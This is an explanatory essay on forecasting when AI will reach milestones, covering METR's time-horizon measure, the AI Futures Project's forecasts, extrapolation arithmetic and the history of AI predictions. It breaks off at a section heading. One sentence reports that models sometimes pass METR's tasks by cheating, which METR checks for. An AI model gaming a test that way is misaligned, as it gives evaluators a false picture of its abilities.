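# Forecasting the pace of AI change, and planning when the date is uncertain

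## What a forecast of AI's pace says

A forecast of AI's pace is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People in the field call this a timeline. They argue most about the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI differ a lot, so a date for it means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

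Forecasters expect AGI sooner than they did a few years ago. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, an American research organisation. It reports that the median estimate for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

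### One forecast, taken apart

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated when AI will take over programming at the companies that build it (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their group, the AI Futures Project, calls this milestone Automated Coder. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the use of AI for coding.

The simplest version of the forecast needs three numbers, and Daniel Kokotajlo's are as follows. The quantity is the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at AI companies, and it starts at 2x, meaning they code twice as fast as they would unaided. The extra speed, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. The threshold is a speed-up of 20x. (Why minus one? An AI that helps nobody still leaves engineers working at 1x, so only the excess is AI's doing.)

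A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. With Kokotajlo's numbers the path looks like this:

| Date | Extra speed | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| September 2028 | 32 | 33x |

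The speed-up passes 20x in about May 2028. If the extra speed instead grew by one unit every five months, reaching 20x would take seven and a half years, until early 2034. In November 2027, after 15 of the 21 months, the speed-up is still below 10x, so a sceptic could reasonably think the forecast was failing even though it was exactly on schedule.

All three numbers rest on some evidence and a good deal of judgement. For the starting value, a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found speed-ups of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR suspected that people who found AI useful had been less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo settled on 2x. For the growth rate, Anthropic employees' answers had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after a correction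 for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The threshold is 32x in the group's fuller model, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because companies can use AI on coding tasks less efficiently than they use people.

Each input is a middle guess, so May 2028 is roughly a middle guess too, about as likely to be too early as too late. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, used different inputs and got a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident, given everything the model leaves out, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The group forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast would not be wrong if a government deliberately slowed AI down and the date slipped.

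### Median, mode and interval

A full forecast spreads its probability over many years, but people who quote it usually give only one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much information this loses, using another of Kokotajlo's forecasts from earlier in 2026. That forecast was for AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, a much higher bar than automated coding.

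The mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. Such AI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive decades from now, and each of those distant years carries a little probability.

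Ord thinks neither 2028 nor 2030 is an adequate summary of Kokotajlo's forecast, because listeners hear "four years" as something like three to five. A smart policymaker who understood the whole distribution would say that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this understates the information in the distribution. A 27% chance by 2028 is a real and quite alarming claim. But a reader who remembers only "2030" will be too surprised if it happens in 2027, and will give up on the forecast too soon if it hasn't happened by 2031.

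### The length of task that AI can finish

Many current forecasts measure AI's ability by time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. Then they had AI models try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each model that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds four times in five. In early 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

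A time horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take a person. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any office worker's job for a day. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would be quicker.

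The time horizon also varies widely with the type of task and the success rate, so a figure quoted without both means little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 the 50% time horizon will be years to decades on programming work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecasts hours or days.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the measure to forecast what level AI would reach by a fixed date, the end of 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest measured 50% time horizon was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked as if it might be faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20%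 chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

By early March, less than two months after making the January forecast, Cotra was calling it much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. In the same post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Measurement was already difficult. METR had so few very long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May it was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

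### Capability, deployment and effect

Everything so far concerns what AI can do in tests or for its own makers. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to treat as one. Capability means a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment means widely used products and workplaces have adopted the ability. Effect means productivity, jobs, security or relations between countries have begun to change measurably.

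New technology can take a long time to raise productivity. After American factories first adopted electricity, the gains took two to four decades to show across whole sectors. That delay isn't a reliable estimate for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

One person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that AI will have no major effect on employment until 2045. If one newspaper article reported the first belief and another reported the second, readers would think two experts disagreed. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers found a more extreme gap. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Some of the 69-year difference must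 come from the wording, since researchers' answers to this kind of question are known to shift with the phrasing, but probably not all of it does.

### Who makes the forecasts

Different kinds of forecasters have different strengths. Surveys of AI researchers show how widely opinions vary among people who know the technical work firsthand, although none of these researchers has a track record of forecasting AGI. Superforecasters, who have a proven record in prediction tournaments (usually on geopolitics), are best at well-defined questions that will be resolved soon. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill extends to distant events without precedent. Trend modellers, such as METR and the AI Futures Project, state their assumptions openly so that others can criticize them, but a trend can't be used to predict when it will end.

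Scenario writers give up likelihood for detail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one is worth writing because it gives people definite hypotheses to examine. Company leaders can make informative forecasts because they see systems that nobody outside has seen and know what they are about to spend, but they also profit when investors believe those forecasts. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of that at around 6%.

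### Where things stand in December 2026

AI agents can now often complete programming jobs that would take people weeks or months, provided the job is well specified and the result is easy to check. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Judgement lags behind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR has also estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI itself. Because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).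 All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Earlier this year, Ord's median for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could seize control of the world if it were hostile was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. These are different milestones, so the 11-year gap somewhat overstates the disagreement, but it is still large for people who read the same evidence.

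### Amara's law

People who have watched technologies come and go often respond to forecasts of rapid change with Amara's law, the idea that we overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank.

Nobody has found where Amara first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the line to 1978 and also gives a similar one from 1965, when the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider called it a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the writer Matt Ridley describes asking Paul Saffo, who had worked under Amara for over a decade. Saffo guessed that the line first appeared in some report from the 1960s or 1970s.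 He added that Amara saw it as an observation or rule of thumb, and was never quite comfortable having a law named after him.

There are decent reasons why Amara's law might hold. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, attributes the early disappointment to friction, since a product that works in the laboratory still has to get through procurement, training, old software and users' habits. The later surprise comes from accumulation, as thousands of firms try things in parallel and build on what works, and no single forecaster can foresee the combined result. Napster showed that people wanted music over the internet, but the licences and payment systems that turned this into an industry took two more decades.

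The saying is too loose to test forecasts against. It doesn't specify how long the short run is or whose estimates count, so almost any history can be made to fit it. Ridley suggests that we expect too much for the first ten years and get it about right at fifteen, but that is a hunch.

Amara's law is also a claim about effects, the last of the three stages. Cotra's forecast was about capability, and it proved too low within weeks, whereas Licklider's one-year version would predict a forecast that was too high. Forecasters may lately have underestimated how soon AI will be able to do things while still overestimating how soon it will change things. In that case, Amara's law would hold for effects but mislead anyone who applied it to capability. Or Cotra's miss may have been one unlucky guess in a noisy year. It is unclear whether recent AI forecasts fit the saying at all.

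## Turning a growth rate into a date

Kokotajlo's coding forecast extrapolated the speed-up of engineers. Many other forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon using the same arithmetic. They take a present value, a doubling time and a threshold, and calculate when the trend will reach the threshold. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the inputs, beginning with the measurement of the time horizon.

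### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure from a statistician's point of view. METR typically times about four engineers on each task, discards the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that dampens outliers (one hour and four hours average to two). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

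Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR also checks the attempts for cheating, since a model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task.

To these results METR fits a curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the model's chance of success, the curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

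The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Once METR finds the α and β that best fit a model's results, it can calculate the 50% and 80% horizons from them.

The two horizons can be far apart. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The first is 5.5 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.57. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would be expected to succeed 36% of the time, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

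A model's 50% horizon largely reflects which tasks it can do, not a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, and its results varied from run to run on the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, so it would move the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. If METR happened to use stronger engineers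 on the harder tasks, that could distort the slope too, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

Nguyen and Fithian found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI models than one that takes two minutes. METR's curve, however, treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

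Models crossed that easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be less impressive than it looks. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because that growth lies beyond it. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

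### New tasks and newer values

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR revised its tasks in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The revision changed the growth rate as well as the individual scores. Two early versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%. With the old models lower and the new ones higher, the line between them became steeper:

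| Period the trend covers | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes partly because METR kept the old values for its oldest models instead of retesting them. AI itself had not changed between the two columns. METR thinks the new tasks are a better set and probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

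In a research note from March 2026, METR reports that another adjustment, fixing a modelling mistake, cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. It adds that such modelling choices matter more as the task set saturates, meaning that models pass too many of the tasks for the scores to distinguish between them. The measure reached its 16-hour limit in May, 14 months after METR first published it. Leading AI tests often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

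METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, is the current one. It adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that the exponential growth has continued on work that a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. For comparison, here are the 50% horizons that METR had published earlier:

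| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | January 2026 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

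These figures predate the March correction, so the later ones are somewhat high.

### The formula

A quantity that starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months will be *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Set that equal to the threshold, solve for *m*, and the result is:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3 hours in April 2026, and the milestone needs an 80% horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours. Then 2,000 ÷ 3 is about 667, and log₂(667) is about 9.4. At four months per doubling, 9.4 doublings take about 38 months, which puts the milestone in June 2029. At 5.5 months per doubling the date is August 2030, and at seven months it is October 2031.

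The table gives the number of months to several thresholds:

| Threshold for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | If one takes 4 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 1.4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5.8 | 23 | 32 | 41 |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 9.4 | 38 | 52 | 66 |
| 6,000 hours (three work-years) | 11.0 | 44 | 60 | 77 |

The date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold, because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while the threshold enters only through a logarithm. Tripling the threshold from one work-year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, which is six months at the fastest rate in the table and eleven at the slowest. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 adds 14 months. The threshold would have to be multiplied by more than eleven to cause the same delay.

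Disagreement about the growth rate also matters more for milestones that are further away. Two people who disagree about whether the doubling time is four months or seven will differ by about four months on when AI can do tasks that take a person a working day, and by more than two years on when it can do tasks that take a work-year. Most of their disagreement could therefore remain unresolved after AI reaches the first milestone.

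Requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast date later. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same as it was for GPT-5, then once AI can complete tasks of a given length 50% of the time, its horizon must double another 2.5 times before it can complete them 80% of the time. At four months per doubling, that takes ten months.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

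Forecasters have misjudged the growth rate in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra relied on the long-run rate and forecast too low, as the previous section describes. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no great leap. METR's first estimate above eight hours came the following February, about six months later than in the fast scenario, and within weeks Cotra apologised for having forecast too little progress.

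Part of the difficulty is that the same data give different growth rates depending on the year the trend starts. METR noted in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that growth might have sped up in 2024. Someone who believes in the speed-up will use the trend since 2024, while someone who thinks it was a blip will use the trend since 2019. With METR's revised doubling times, the work-year example gives a date in the summer of 2028 using the trend since 2024, and in the spring of 2031 using the trend since 2019.

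Thresholds are harder to check than growth rates, because nobody can observe them until the milestone happens. No experiment has shown that an AI with an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours could replace a company's programmers. That figure is a guess, and forecasters revise it when a new model impresses or disappoints them. Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, these revisions move it less than one might fear, at least while the guesses stay within a factor of ten or so.

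### When the trend bends

The formula also needs the doubling time to stay constant, and growth in the real world usually runs into some limit. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential, slows down, and levels off at a ceiling. If *E* is the exponential and *C* is the ceiling, the S-curve is:

*E* ÷ (1 + *E*/*C*)

While *E* is small compared with *C*, the bracket is close to 1 and the two curves practically coincide. Take an exponential that starts at 2 hours and doubles every four months, next to two S-curves that start the same way, one with a ceiling of 128 hours and the other with a ceiling ten times higher:

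| Month | Exponential (hours) | S-curve, ceiling 128 | S-curve, ceiling 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 26 | 31 |
| 20 | 64 | 43 | 61 |
| 24 | 128 | 64 | 116 |
| 28 | 256 | 85 | 213 |

After a year, the lower S-curve is only about a tenth below the exponential. By month 24, one of the curves is half as high as another and will never double again, but a measurement as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 still couldn't tell them apart. Its interval ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it.

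METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the measurements lead to very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did fit one, using results up to November 2025. Their curve had its inflection, the point where growth stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025, and it matched the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did. They claimed only that the data couldn't rule out an imminent plateau.

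Their closer match counts for less than it seems. They measured the errors in minutes, so the few newest models, with by far the longest horizons, dominated the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives GPT-2 as much say as GPT-5. (Ge and colleagues grant that the two fits aren't directly comparable.)

A later measurement also counts against the simple curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection. At this curve's inflection, in June 2025, the best measured horizons were between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling must have been around three or four hours. Eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

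The paper's second model is more durable. It treats capability as the product of several technologies that each follow their own S-curve. As one flattens, the next rises, so the product can look exponential throughout. Ge and colleagues think this happened when companies began training models to reason step by step, just as building bigger models was bringing smaller gains. They estimate that growth from reasoning would pass its inflection point in June 2026.

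The growth that METR reported in November shows no sign of slowing, but an exponential made of stacked S-curves still lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding the next one, and nobody can tell from the chart whether they will. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates each horizon, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential is purely an observed pattern. There is no law behind it from which anyone could work out when it must stop.

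### When it steepens

A trend can also bend upwards. People usually expect this because AI helps to build the next AI. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.4 doublings needed to reach a work-year then take 25 months instead of 38. If each takes 10% more time instead, they take 58 months. A change that would be hard to notice from one doubling to the next therefore moves the date by a year or more in either direction.

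In the faster case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The trend would break before any machine became infinitely capable in August 2029, but the shrinking doubling time explains why forecasters who expect the growth rate to rise can arrive at dates that sound absurd to those who don't.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. That estimate prompted Cotra to work through how strong this feedback might be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so to double the overall pace, a company would need to find better methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for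 experiments, so if labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the speed-up of labour is by now around tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

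A feedback loop in which a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress loses much of that gain. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up researchers enough to outweigh the extra effort the next improvement requires. One year of doubled speed at a single company is compatible with either outcome.

The curve can also steepen because of how people define the measure. People fail at long tasks too, so one could compare AI's success rate with that of people given the same task. Once AI's rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, there may be no length at which AI drops behind. Its horizon relative to people is then infinite, even if its abilities are ordinary. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers it plausible that such a horizon would become infinite in finite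 time, but concedes that the underlying trend is noisy. METR's published horizons don't work this way, since METR counts only the people who succeeded, but the example shows how much the choice of measure can affect a curve.

### When the measure isn't the target

This calculation assumes that the time horizon on METR's tasks tracks whatever the forecaster cares about. If AI's horizon on the target work is a fixed fraction of its horizon on METR's tasks, the forecast date moves back by a fixed number of doublings. For example, if the fraction is one tenth, the date is 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. If the fraction shrinks over time, the horizon on the target work doubles more slowly than the horizon on METR's tasks, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

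Some evidence supports the milder case across subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, all doubling every two to six months, and software was not an outlier. But these fields all have well-defined questions and checkable answers, so the comparison is only weak evidence about messier work.

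*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from tests are 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times what Google found, and that the gap is growing. A steady factor of 33 would delay the forecast date by about five doublings, or 20 months, but a growing one would eventually delay it by more than any allowance made today.

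### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built the best-known forecasting model that uses METR's measure as an input. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder described in the previous section, which the original version forecast using time horizons alone.

The model measures progress in effective compute rather than applying the formula above directly. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. One input is a judgment about the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need. Another is the present doubling time, which is used to work out how much the horizon currently lengthens as effective compute grows. Together, they give the effective compute that the milestone requires. The model then simulates how fast companies will reach that level, with AI itself doing part of the research. This lets the trend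 steepen by an amount the user can adjust.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), changed both inputs. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because of METR's revised tasks and the new models' results, and lowered the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In the simple formula, starting from 3 hours, the two changes would move the date from 60 months away to 38. The shorter doubling time accounts for 14 to 16 of those 22 months, depending on which change one makes first, and the lower horizon accounts for the rest. In the full model, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier.

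By August, Lifland and colleagues had become unhappy with time horizons as the sole basis for a forecast, for two reasons. People disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen, and with nine or more doublings to go, that disagreement can produce vastly different dates. The second, more fundamental reason is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and perhaps no finite one does.

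It isn't hard to see how that could be. Imagine an AI that can finish any self-contained task with a checkable result, even one that would take a person ten years, but can't work out what the company ought to build or notice that an instruction was a mistake. The company would still want its engineers. Its AI would have as long a horizon as anyone cared to measure and would not be an Automated Coder. In the formula the threshold would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. A steepening trend of the kind described above does, in finite time, so a forecaster can put in an infinite requirement and still get a date out. That date would then rest almost entirely on how much steepening the forecaster had chosen.

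The paper's preferred replacement is coding uplift, its term for the speed-up that AI gives to engineers. Its threshold has a more natural meaning, because an AI that makes engineers 20 or 30 times as fast is plainly close to replacing them. Going from an extra speed of 1 to 19 also takes only 4.2 doublings, less than half the number in the work-year example, so errors in the growth rate accumulate less. Raising the threshold from 20x to the fuller model's 32x would add only three and a half months.

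Using uplift replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. Because the formula uses the extra speed, small differences in today's value can shift the date a great deal. If engineers are now 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range that METR's study found, then at five months per doubling they reach 20x in 33 months. If they are four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, they reach it in 13 months. Uplift is probably still the better choice, since researchers can at least try to measure the starting point now.

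The other addition was revenue. Revenue reflects what customers actually pay, whereas engineers can overestimate how much faster they work. In April the authors noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year, or doubling every 3.6 months. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and sales staff, and it is even less clear what level of revenue would mark the end of human programming.

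Each author now weights the three methods, and the model combines them. The authors were surprised that the methods gave similar dates, and they take this as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the dates are not fully independent. Each method only sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need, and the same simulation then calculates how quickly companies reach it, so a mistake in the simulation would shift all three dates together. The three authors use the same model with their own inputs and adjustments, and in August 2026 their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

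## Checking the record: early AI predictions and other technologies

The AI Futures Project's dates are all in the future, so nobody can grade them yet. But people have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasts of other technologies go back further. Together, these older forecasts give a base rate, meaning how often forecasts of this kind come true.

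### The predictions of the 1960s and 1970s

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985, companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's hand-written rules to one narrow job, such as checking orders for computers. Simon's prediction is still unmet in 2026, when no machine can do everything a plumber does.

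Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, seemed to expect faster progress. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot that could find its way around a few rooms. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Colleagues told Darrach that this was a bit hasty and that 15 years was more realistic. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. No such machine existed by 1978, when the eight years ended, and the British and American governments had cut their funding for AI.

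Some sceptics also made poor predictions. In 1965, the year of Simon's prediction, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong recalled in a talk on the history of AI predictions.

Famous predictions are a biased sample because people remember the bold ones. In the early 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people who made well-known public predictions before 1980. Most of the scientists he surveyed apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, which was correct, but people rarely quote their forecasts.

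### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to look beyond the famous predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He made no adjustment to dates for superintelligence or for AI slightly below human level.

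Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, so about a third fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. The hint is weak because human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be wrong. A prediction that will turn out to be right can't be distinguished from the others until its date arrives. A 2012 prediction of "twenty years" meant 2032, which is within a year of Metaculus's recent median for AGI.

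Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so people don't seem to do this.

Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. This was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and they took it to record whether the predictor was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions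 again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups do look different. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, which is hardly surprising, since someone who thought it was a century away would probably have chosen another job. The table can't settle which group is right. (Surveys of researchers from 2016 on put the same question to many people at once and so avoid some of this sorting.)

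Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight has held up better. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Insight depends on somebody having a new idea, and they thought forecasts of it needed much wider error bars. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. An extrapolated trend like METR's is a forecast of grind, even if insights keep the trend going.

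### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

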